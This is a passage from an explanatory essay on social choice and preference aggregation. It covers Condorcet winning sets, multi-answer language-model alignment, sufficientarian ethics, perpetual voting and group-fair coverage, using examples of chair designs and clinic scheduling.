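Boehmer and colleagues also work out how the guarantee weakens when the language model makes mistakes. Suppose its predicted ratings are off by at most one point, and each statement it writes has at least 80% as many supporters as the best possible one. The guarantee then applies only to groups 25% larger than usual, and only if there is some level that the missing statement reaches for everyone in the group, while each of them rates their own statement more than two points below it. No method can guarantee a smaller gap than two points with predictions this inaccurate. If predictions could be off by three points, the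 gap would have to be more than six points, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 6, so the guarantee would be useless. GPT-4o's average error in the abortion pilot was 0.93, so some individual errors could have been that large.

Their program, PROSE, needs only some text from each person. They tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 participants in a Polis discussion about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. GPT-4o, rather than people, scored the results from 1 to 6, using a more elaborate prompt than the one PROSE uses. PROSE averaged 3.4 to 3.9 depending on the dataset, 0.2 to 0.6 points above the best alternative on each.

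On the obesity drug reviews, PROSE scored 3.39. GPT-4o scored 3.15 when asked for typical opinions without being given any reviews, and 2.75 when given all of them. A language model may be able to generate roughly what people say about a familiar subject without their reviews, so these tests give limited evidence about how well PROSE represents a particular group.

### Satisfied compared with what?

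When satisfaction means approving of at least one chosen option, no fixed number of options is always enough. A few options can achieve much more if satisfaction is relative, meaning that a person is dissatisfied only if they prefer a particular rival to every chosen option.

Suppose 100 buyers rank 100 chair designs. Buyer 1 likes design 1 best, then 2, then 3, and so on to 100. Buyer 2 starts with design 2 and continues in the same order, with design 1 last, and the other buyers follow the same pattern. If the maker offers only design 100, 99 buyers would rather have design 99. The same happens with any other single design. This is an extreme form of *Condorcet's paradox*, in which every option loses a majority vote to another option.

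Now suppose the maker offers designs 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Only 19 buyers, numbers 41 to 59, prefer design 59 to all five, and no other rival design attracts more than 19. If each buyer accepts only their favourite, the menu covers 5% of buyers. The other 95 all want a design that is missing, but not the same one.

### Condorcet winning sets

In 2011, Elkind, Lang and Saffidine defined a *Condorcet winning set* as a set of candidates such that no majority of voters prefers an outside candidate to every member of the set. They asked whether a small set of this kind always exists, and found an election in which no two candidates form one.

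They also used a greedy argument to prove that the required number grows slowly with the number of candidates. Some candidate must beat or tie at least half of the others in head-to-head votes. The procedure adds that candidate to the set, removes everyone it beats or ties, and repeats with those who remain. With 1,000 candidates, this takes at most ten picks. As in set cover, each pick covers as much as possible, but it covers rival candidates instead of voters.

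Charikar, Lassota and colleagues (2024), in *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority*, proved that six candidates are always enough, however many candidates and voters there are. Earlier work had implied a limit of 32. Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025), in *A Few Good Choices*, lowered the number to five. It is still unknown whether the smallest number that is always enough is three, four or five, according to *Condorcet Dimension and Pareto Optimality for Matchings and Beyond* (2026). *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (2026) shows that four are enough if voters and candidates are points on a plane and voters prefer nearer candidates.

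*An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2026) gives a short proof of the five-candidate theorem. The proof uses a lottery over the candidates. Each voter grades a candidate by the probability that the voter prefers that candidate to one drawn at random from the lottery.

1. For any threshold $t$, there is a lottery under which no candidate gets a grade above $t$ from more than a share $1-t$ of voters.
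2. Draw $k$ candidates from this lottery. Call a draw good enough for a voter if everything the voter likes better has a grade above $t$. Each draw fails this test with probability at most $t$, so all $k$ fail with probability at most $t^k$. Some set of $k$ candidates must therefore fail for at most a share $t^k$ of voters.
3. Anyone who prefers a rival to the whole set either has no good enough candidate in the set or gives the rival a grade above $t$. At most $1-t+t^k$ of voters can be in one of these positions.

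The first step works because a voter can give a grade above $t$ to at most a share $1-t$ of the lottery's draws, just as at most a tenth of a class can be in its top tenth. If the lottery includes only the candidates that get such grades most often, no other candidate gets them more often. This definition is circular because the grades depend on the lottery, but a suitable lottery exists by a fixed-point theorem.

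For $k=5$, the best threshold is about 0.669, which gives

$$1-0.669+0.669^5\approx0.465.$$

There is therefore some menu of five options for which at most about 46.5% of people prefer any given outside option to all five. With four options, the same formula gives about 53%, which is too high to rule out a majority.

The theorem's 46.5% limit applies to one rival at a time, and different rivals can attract different people, so it doesn't guarantee that 53.5% of people are satisfied outright. In the chair example, designs 59, 79 and 99 each attract a different 19 buyers, so 57 buyers prefer at least one of the three to everything on the menu. People without a complaint may also find every option unacceptable. If every available chair hurts everyone's back, five chairs can still form a Condorcet winning set with 0% coverage. A satisfied person can also have a complaint if they accept a chair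 on the menu but prefer one that was left out.

Song and colleagues also object that comparing a rival with a person's favourite member of a large set can be too weak a test. If a conference accepts 20 papers, a rejected author won't be convinced by hearing that most reviewers thought the rejected paper was worse than their favourite of the 20. They therefore let each person compare the rival with their $t$-th favourite member, where $t$ is now a whole number. This makes sense when people benefit from the whole set, but for office chairs the favourite is the right comparison.

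### Choosing the menu at random

A menu chosen partly at random has a much better guarantee. The next table shows the smallest share of people who find something on the menu at least as good as any one rival. For random menus, the figure is an average over the possible draws.

| Options on the menu | Fixed menu, from the proof above | Limit on any guarantee for a fixed menu | Random menu |
|---|---|---|---|
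| 1 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 38% | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 53% | 67% | 83% |
| 10 | 70% | 82% | 91% |

The last column is $k/(k+1)$. With approvals, the greedy coverage rule achieves this without randomness because it limits the number of unsatisfied people who approve the same option to $n/(k+1)$. Rankings are harder because someone can complain even if the menu includes their second choice.

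Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, apply the random version to language models. For each prompt, a model writes $k$ answers and the user chooses one. The model wins against a rival answer if the user likes at least one of the $k$ answers as much as the rival. Cai and Zheng prove that a single model, sampled $k$ times, can win with probability at least $k/(k+1)$ against any one rival, which is 1/2 with one answer and 3/4 with three. They call the property *asymptotic universal alignment* because the probability approaches 1 as the number of answers grows.

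No method can guarantee more in general. Suppose there are 100 possible answers and every ranking of them is equally common among users. For any menu of three answers, a quarter of users then prefer a given missing answer to all three. A rival chosen at random is sometimes already on the menu, which raises the menu's win rate slightly, from 75% to 75.75%. This increase shrinks towards zero as the number of possible answers grows.

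### Why training for the majority wastes extra answers

Suppose 51% of users prefer a blunt answer and 49% prefer a gentle one. One existing method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, trains a model to win at least half of its comparisons against any other model. Here, the best strategy is always to give the blunt answer. Sampling the model three times produces three blunt answers, so 49% of users still prefer a rival model's gentle answer. Cai and Zheng prove that for some populations, no number of samples raises this method's guarantee noticeably above 50%.

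One proposal is to reward an answer for beating $k$ others at once, all written by copies of the same model. If the copies nearly always give blunt answers, another blunt answer gains nothing because it only ties with them, but a gentle answer wins whenever the user prefers gentleness. The training therefore pushes the model towards variety until neither style has an advantage.

With three answers per user, the balance in this example is about 50.3% blunt and 49.7% gentle. About 87.5% of users see at least one answer in the style they prefer, compared with 51% under majority training. The rest get three answers in the other style because the model writes each answer independently. Writing at least one answer in each style would satisfy everyone here, but Cai and Zheng avoid training a model to choose whole sets of answers because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with $k$.

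The general guarantee follows from symmetry. If the model writes $k+1$ answers independently, the user strictly prefers any particular one to all the others with probability at most $1/(k+1)$. If, after training, no other way of answering would do better against $k$ independent answers from the model than the model itself does, then an answer produced another way also beats all $k$ with probability at most $1/(k+1)$.

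The guarantee is weaker if the rival can also give several answers. Three answers are guaranteed to match or beat any pair of rival answers only half of the time. If the rival must also write its answers independently, a model trained for that contest can guarantee 60%.

Cai and Zheng did not test the training on language models. They show that the right kind of balance is a resting point of ordinary gradient training, but not that training will always reach it. Another procedure has a proven rate of progress but requires storing many earlier versions of the model. Like the theorem about five candidates, their guarantee is relative, so a 75% win rate doesn't mean that 75% of users find an acceptable answer.

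### Reading three answers or one

A user who gets three answers instead of one has to read them all, notice how they differ and pick one. They have to do this for every prompt, whereas a user offered a menu of models can choose once and keep the same model.

A second answer raises the guarantee by about 17 percentage points, a third adds 8 and a fourth adds 5. Someone who wants each extra answer to add at least five points would stop at four answers. A 90% guarantee takes nine answers, which few people would want to read for an everyday question.

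Some users will read only the first answer. If a model trained to give three answers gives only one, its guaranteed win rate is 25%, compared with 50% for a model trained to give one. The developer therefore needs to know how many answers people will read.

A program could choose for the user, as Cai and Zheng suggest, but it would make mistakes. In the example with blunt and gentle answers, about 75% of users see both styles. If the program picks the right style for 80% of them, about 72.5% of all users end up with the style they prefer. If it picks at random, about 50% do, which is slightly worse than always giving the blunt answer.

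A menu of answers doesn't help when a group needs one shared statement. For this case, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, propose giving minorities a veto in proportion to their size. A group with 30% of the people can block a statement if all its members prefer the same 70% of the alternatives to it, or slightly more in the version that allows for sampling error. Suppose a language model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a small minority, and a narrow majority likes the insulting one best. A majority vote could select the insulting one, but under the proposed rule a minority of 5% could block it because all its members prefer the other 99%.

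## What is owed to the people left unsatisfied

By stopping at 92% coverage, the chair maker accepts that eight of its 100 buyers won't get a chair they like. Stopping there is defensible only if three moral assumptions hold: every person counts once, one acceptable option is enough for anyone, and it is permissible to leave a stated share of people without one.

When resources are limited, often no method can satisfy everyone. Suppose six people can have two of three options, where X suits persons 1, 2 and 3, Y suits 3, 4 and 5, and Z suits 5, 6 and 1. Any two options satisfy five people and leave one out. Each person belongs to a group of three who share an option, and a group that size is entitled to justified representation. But Brill, Israel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Individual Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* that no rule can always satisfy every member of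 such groups.

A coverage rule at least makes the trade-off visible, because the chooser has to state how many people may go without and can see how many more the next option would satisfy. The chooser also bases each new pick on the people who are still unsatisfied.

### A town and its villages

The assumptions are harder to defend when the unsatisfied people have something in common. Suppose a health service wants to run a clinic for 1,000 patients on as few days of the week as possible. 900 of the patients live in a town and 100 live in villages with few buses. Each patient needs only one day they can attend.

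| Day | Townspeople who can attend | Villagers who can attend |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 600 | 0 |
| Tuesday | The other 300 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 250 of Tuesday's 300 | 40 |
| Thursday | 0 | 85, including Wednesday's 40 |
| Friday | 0 | The other 15 |

With a 90% target, the greedy rule picks Monday and then Tuesday, because Tuesday adds 300 people and Wednesday would add only 290. The two days satisfy 900 people, which meets the target, so the rule stops without satisfying any villagers. The result still provides justified representation, because with two places a group needs 500 people to be entitled to anything.

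If the service instead requires 80% coverage in each group, it must satisfy 720 townspeople and 80 villagers. The town needs two days, since no single day suits 720 of its residents. The villages need Thursday, because Wednesday and Friday together suit only 55 villagers. The shortest menu therefore has three days, and Monday, Tuesday and Thursday satisfy 985 people.

The villagers lose out because the rule stops once it reaches its target. With three days to fill and no target, the plain rule would have picked Thursday third.

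### Just over the line

The assumption that one acceptable option is enough resembles *sufficientarianism*, the view in political philosophy that what matters is whether people have enough. Its *headcount* version tries to maximise the number of people who do. *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (Shields, 2012) lists Harry Frankfurt's 1987 essay *Equality as a Moral Ideal* among the works that advocate it. For Frankfurt, people have enough money when they are content with what they have, or when it would be reasonable for them to be. People who approve an option express a similar contentment with it.

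A headcount is flawed because it favours people who just miss the threshold. Suppose a patient counts as satisfied if they can reach the clinic within 30 minutes, and the health service can pay for one new bus route. One route would cut the journey for 20 people from 35 minutes to 28. The other would cut it for 15 people from three hours to 40 minutes. A headcount favours the first route because it would satisfy 20 more people, while the second would satisfy none. It would still favour the first route if that route took a bus away from the other 15 people and lengthened their journey to four hours. Philosophers call this kind of case an upward transfer.

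Roger Crisp's version of sufficientarianism avoids this result. He bases it on the compassion of an impartial spectator, who gives priority to the worse off only when they are badly off. One simple way to apply the idea is to add up the minutes by which journeys exceed the limit. The first route removes 5 excess minutes for each of 20 people, or 100 in total. The second removes 140 for each of 15 people, or 2,100, so it is much better by this measure. The chooser then needs to know how far each person is from having enough, which a yes-or-no approval doesn't record.

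Paula Casal separates two claims that sufficientarians tend to make together. The positive claim is that it matters whether people are above the threshold, and the negative claim is that certain other distributive concerns don't matter. Someone choosing a menu can accept the positive claim without the negative one. For instance, they could set a coverage target and then, among the menus that reach it, pick the one that gives the worst-off patients the shortest journeys.

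Shields also rejects indifference to people who already have enough. In his view, we have weighty reasons to make sure people have enough, and once they do, our reasons for helping them further change in kind. *Why not More Equality?* notes that this is compatible with caring about the inequalities that remain. So the health service could still try to shorten a 25-minute journey, but for different reasons than it would a three-hour one.

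*Justice, Thresholds and Claims of Sufficientarianism* (2021) discusses another common objection, that no such threshold exists. For example, a journey of 31 minutes is hardly worse than one of 29. The objection is weaker where crossing the threshold makes a real difference, such as missing the last bus home.

Sufficientarians give much less support to the third assumption, that some people may go without. Knight writes in *Enough Is Too Much* that the standard view gives absolute priority to getting people enough, or as close to enough as possible, over other distributive goals. A chair maker who took this view would have to build a separate chair for each of twenty fussy buyers before improving anything for anyone else. Knight considers such demands excessive, partly because of how they treat the size of benefits and the number of people who receive them. He suggests that sufficientarians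 balance having enough against other considerations.

A target share is a crude way to strike this balance. It limits what the chooser spends on the last few people, regardless of who they are or how badly off they will be.

### The same people every time

A 90% target would be easy to accept if the tenth of people who went without were picked at random each time. Over five choices, a given person's chance of missing out every time would be $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. But if the same 100 villagers miss out each time, they get nothing from any of the five.

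Majority voting has this problem more severely. *Beyond Proportional Individual Guarantees for Binary Perpetual Voting* (2024) describes a parliament where the same 51 of 100 members win thousands of votes in a row and the other 49 never win. Martin Lackner introduced *perpetual voting* for such cases. A perpetual voting rule makes a series of decisions, each based on current approvals and past results, without information about what people will want later.

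One family of these rules gives each person a weight that depends on how often they have lost, then chooses the option with the highest total weight. This also works with a greedy coverage rule. Suppose the health service can afford only two days a week and chooses them again each week. Each patient has a weight of one, plus one for every earlier week in which they could attend neither day. The service always chooses Monday first, with a total weight of 600, and chooses the second day as follows.

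| Week | Tuesday's count | Wednesday's count | Thursday's count | Second day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 290 | 85 | Tuesday |
| 2 | 300 | 330 | 170 | Wednesday |
| 3 | 350 | 330 | 215 | Tuesday |
| 4 | 350 | 370 | 300 | Wednesday |
| 5 | 400 | 370 | 345 | Tuesday |
| 6 | 400 | 410 | 430 | Thursday |

Forty villagers can attend in the second week, and another 45 in the sixth. The 15 who can come only on Friday will wait more than half a year, because there are so few of them that their weight has to grow very large before the rule picks Friday. Researchers call an unbroken run of losses a *dry spell*, and a health service would probably want a firm limit on how long one can last.

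*Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) describes two other requirements from Lackner's work. If each person approves only one option, and it's the same one every round, each option should win in proportion to its number of supporters. And a round in which one option satisfies everybody shouldn't affect the other rounds. But *Perpetual Voting* (2021) proves that rules whose weights depend only on past wins, or only on past losses, can meet at most one of the basic requirements.

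Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and Dominik Peters instead ask how many decisions a group deserves. Their AIhub article *Proportional aggregation of preferences for sequential decision making* (2024) describes five friends who choose an outing each week for five weeks. Three always approve of the cinema, so a majority vote picks it every time, and the other two never get an outing they like. Under the proportional standard, a group's share of the decisions depends on its size and on how often its members agree. The three friends make up 60% of the group and agree in all five weeks, so they deserve three decisions. The other two make up 40% but agree in only three weeks, so they deserve 40% of three, or 1.2, which rounds down to one.

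The researchers also tested proportional rules on data from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. Each person had answered only about 14 questions, so the researchers trained one model of preferences per country and used it to cast that country's votes on a series of dilemmas. Proportional rules spread satisfaction across countries more evenly than a single model trained on everyone's answers, and average satisfaction was only slightly lower. Because the voters were countries, the test can't show how minorities within each country fared.

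Taking turns works only if a later win makes up for an earlier loss. A villager who needs treatment this week gains little from a clinic day in week six. Giving more weight to people who lost earlier also rewards those who falsely claim to be unsatisfied. The chooser also has to decide whether someone who skipped a vote has lost. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes software delegates for people who don't take part.

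### When a large group wants more

The 600 Monday patients could also complain. They make up 60% of the population but have one clinic day out of three, while Thursday serves only 85 people. If Monday has room for all 600, a second day would only be a convenience. But if crowding means a four-hour wait, Monday may not be acceptable to them, even though they approved it. The chooser should then limit how many people each option can satisfy and count a second Monday session as a separate option.

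In other cases a large group wants more because its members would use several options. Brill and colleagues give an example that fits a film club with eight members and four screenings. Members 1 to 4 all like films A and B. Member 5 likes C, D and E, while members 6, 7 and 8 like only C, only D and only E, respectively. Greedy coverage picks A, C, D and E, so everyone gets a film they like, but members 1 to 4, who make up half of the club, get only one of the four screenings. Extended justified representation would require both A and B, which would leave member 6, 7 or 8 with nothing.

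No menu of four can meet both demands. When choosing films, the member left with nothing seems to have the stronger complaint, but on an elected council, the half of the voters with only one seat would seem to have it.

### Separate targets for each group

The most direct protection for the villagers is a coverage target for each group, like the chair maker's separate target for hospital buyers. That method added up capped counts of people. Ali, Babaei and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Time-Critical Influence Maximization in Social Networks*, add up capped shares of each group instead. If $\mathrm{cov}_g(W)$ is coverage within group $g$ and $t$ is the target, the rule picks the option that most increases

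$$\sum_g \min\{\mathrm{cov}_g(W),\,t\}$$

and stops when every group has reached $t$. Coverage in any two groups can then differ by at most $1-t$, or 20 percentage points with an 80% target.

For the clinic, Thursday scores 0.80 in the first round (capped from 0.85), Wednesday 0.68 and Monday 0.67. The rule picks Thursday, then Monday. Tuesday and Wednesday then tie, because either would take the town past its target. The service can choose Tuesday, which satisfies more people. Thursday comes first because 85 villagers are a larger share of the village than 600 townspeople are of the town, an order that would be hard to defend if the money ran out after one day.

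Ali and colleagues studied how news, such as a job vacancy, spreads through a network. The options are people who hear the news first and may pass it on, and a person is covered if the news reaches them before a deadline. In a simulated network, 350 people belonged to one group and 150 to another, with most links inside the groups. When the target was to reach 20% of everyone, the plain greedy rule met it while leaving coverage of the smaller group far below 20%. Requiring 20% coverage in each group took slightly more starting people. With 30 starting people chosen by the plain rule, the news reached about 30% of the larger group and 2% of the smaller one.

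Setting targets for groups can add many options to the menu. In the worst case, groups share no options, and the menu has to be as long as the best menus for each group put together. The chooser also has to decide which groups get a target. Under the 80% rule, the 15 Friday villagers still have no clinic day. If they all use wheelchairs and depend on an accessible bus that runs only on Fridays, the service has drawn its groups badly. But the more finely it divides the population, the closer the targets come to requiring full coverage, since an 80% target for a group of one person can be met only by satisfying that person.

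Nguyen and Thai (2020), in *Minimum Robust Multi-Submodular Cover for Fairness*, study this problem for any number of groups, each with its own target. They prove that with $m$ groups, no fast method can guarantee a menu shorter than about $\ln m$ times the minimum, unless P = NP. They also consider menus that must still meet every target after losing some of their options. The clinic can't meet that requirement even with all five days. If staff illness cancels Thursday, only 55 villagers can attend on another day, so the service would need a new option, such as a second bus.

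### Fair menus and fair coverage

Some research on "fair cover" seeks fairness among the options selected, rather than among the people they satisfy. *Fair Submodular Cover* (Chen, Xing and colleagues, 2024) divides the options into groups and looks for the shortest menu that reaches a target while keeping each group's share of the selected options within set limits. One test used 5,000 users of the streaming site Twitch, who between them spoke six languages. The task was to select a few users whose connections covered a large part of the network. More than 80% of the users selected by the plain greedy rule spoke English. The fair methods selected a much more even mix of languages, but they needed more users.

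The method with the best guarantee in that work was slow. *Bicriteria Algorithms for Submodular Cover with Partition and Fairness Constraints* (Chen, Chen and Crawford, 2026) presents a method that gets a similar guarantee with far fewer calculations. It adds options in blocks, each of which draws on the groups in the right proportions. Apart from a constant factor, its guarantee matches the plain greedy rule's guarantee for a menu that may fall slightly short of its target.

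Limits on the menu make sense when the options are people, such as members of a panel, because being selected is a benefit, but they don't ensure fair coverage. If the health service reserved a third of its days for the villages, it could pick Monday, Tuesday and Friday and satisfy only 15 of the 100 villagers.

Choosing at random can loosen such limits. *Beyond Submodularity* (2023) requires each group to get its minimum number of places only on average, over a lottery between possible menus. A health service with two clinic days a week could fix one and draw lots between Tuesday and Thursday for the other. This gives the villagers a fair chance, but each week those who lose the draw still have no clinic. When the choice recurs, a fixed rota provides the same average without long runs of bad luck.

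### Weights, priority and a reserved place

With only two clinic days, no menu can reach 80% in both groups, so the service has to decide how much overall coverage to give up for the villagers.

| Method | Days | Townspeople | Villagers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts once | Monday, Tuesday | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Villagers count double | Monday, Wednesday | 850 | 40 | 890 |
| Worst-served group next | Monday, Thursday | 600 | 85 | 685 |

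A small extra weight for villagers is enough to change the choice here. Once each villager counts for more than 1.25 townspeople, Wednesday beats Tuesday, so 40 villagers gain a day and 50 townspeople lose one. Thursday wins only when a villager counts for more than about 5.6 townspeople. The service therefore has to justify the specific weight it uses, and no weight guarantees the villagers a minimum in every case.

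The weight can also depend on how many people in a group are already satisfied. Ali and colleagues apply a function that rises more and more slowly, such as a square root, to each group's count and add the results. With the square root, Monday and Tuesday score $\sqrt{900}+\sqrt{0}=30$, Monday and Wednesday score $\sqrt{850}+\sqrt{40}\approx35.5$, and Monday and Thursday score 33.7, so this method also chooses Wednesday. In the researchers' tests, a logarithm narrowed the gap between groups more than a square root did, but reached fewer people overall.

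Under the last method in the table, the service starts with the most popular day and then gives each pick to the group with the lowest coverage. This does the most for the villagers, but 215 fewer people have a clinic day than under the plain rule. Mitic and colleagues found a similar conflict between reducing mean regret and reducing worst-group regret in their study of chatbots. Strict priority can also waste many picks if people in the worst-served group have scattered needs. Suppose each villager could attend at only one hour, and no two villagers could attend at the same hour. After picking Monday, which covers two-thirds of the town, the service would add 67 hours, each for one villager, before it added Tuesday for 300 townspeople.

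With a reserved last pick, fairness requires only one extra option. The plain rule runs until it reaches its target, and then the group with the lowest coverage gets the option that satisfies the most of its members. For the clinic, this adds Thursday, making three days in total, the same number as with group targets. The service knows in advance that it will need one extra day, but the villagers don't know how many of them that day will satisfy. If their needs were scattered across different days, it might satisfy only a few.

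### Compensation and a way out

Any of these methods will leave some people unsatisfied, but the chooser may be able to help them without adding another option. Suppose another clinic day costs $1,000 a week, a taxi to the clinic on an existing day costs $30 per patient, and everyone attends weekly. Taxis for the 85 Thursday patients would cost $2,550 a week, so opening on Thursday is cheaper. Taxis for the 15 Friday patients would cost $450, which is less than opening on Friday. The two cost the same at about 33 patients.

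Taxis are a good substitute because they get patients to the same clinic. Money is a worse substitute when people lose something they can't buy elsewhere, such as a say in a public decision. A separate arrangement for a few people is also easy to cut in the next budget, so the service should commit to it when adopting the menu and include its cost when comparing menus.

The chooser owes less to people who can go elsewhere. A buyer who dislikes all three chairs can buy one from another firm, so the chair maker owes them little beyond an honest description of what it sells. The villagers may have no other clinic, and they pay for this one through their taxes. A public body therefore has a much stronger duty to find them an alternative, and reaching 90% coverage doesn't fulfil that duty. The same is true when the chooser has ruled out the only option someone would accept because it is unsafe.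 That person has no claim to the unsafe option, but they still need a safe one.
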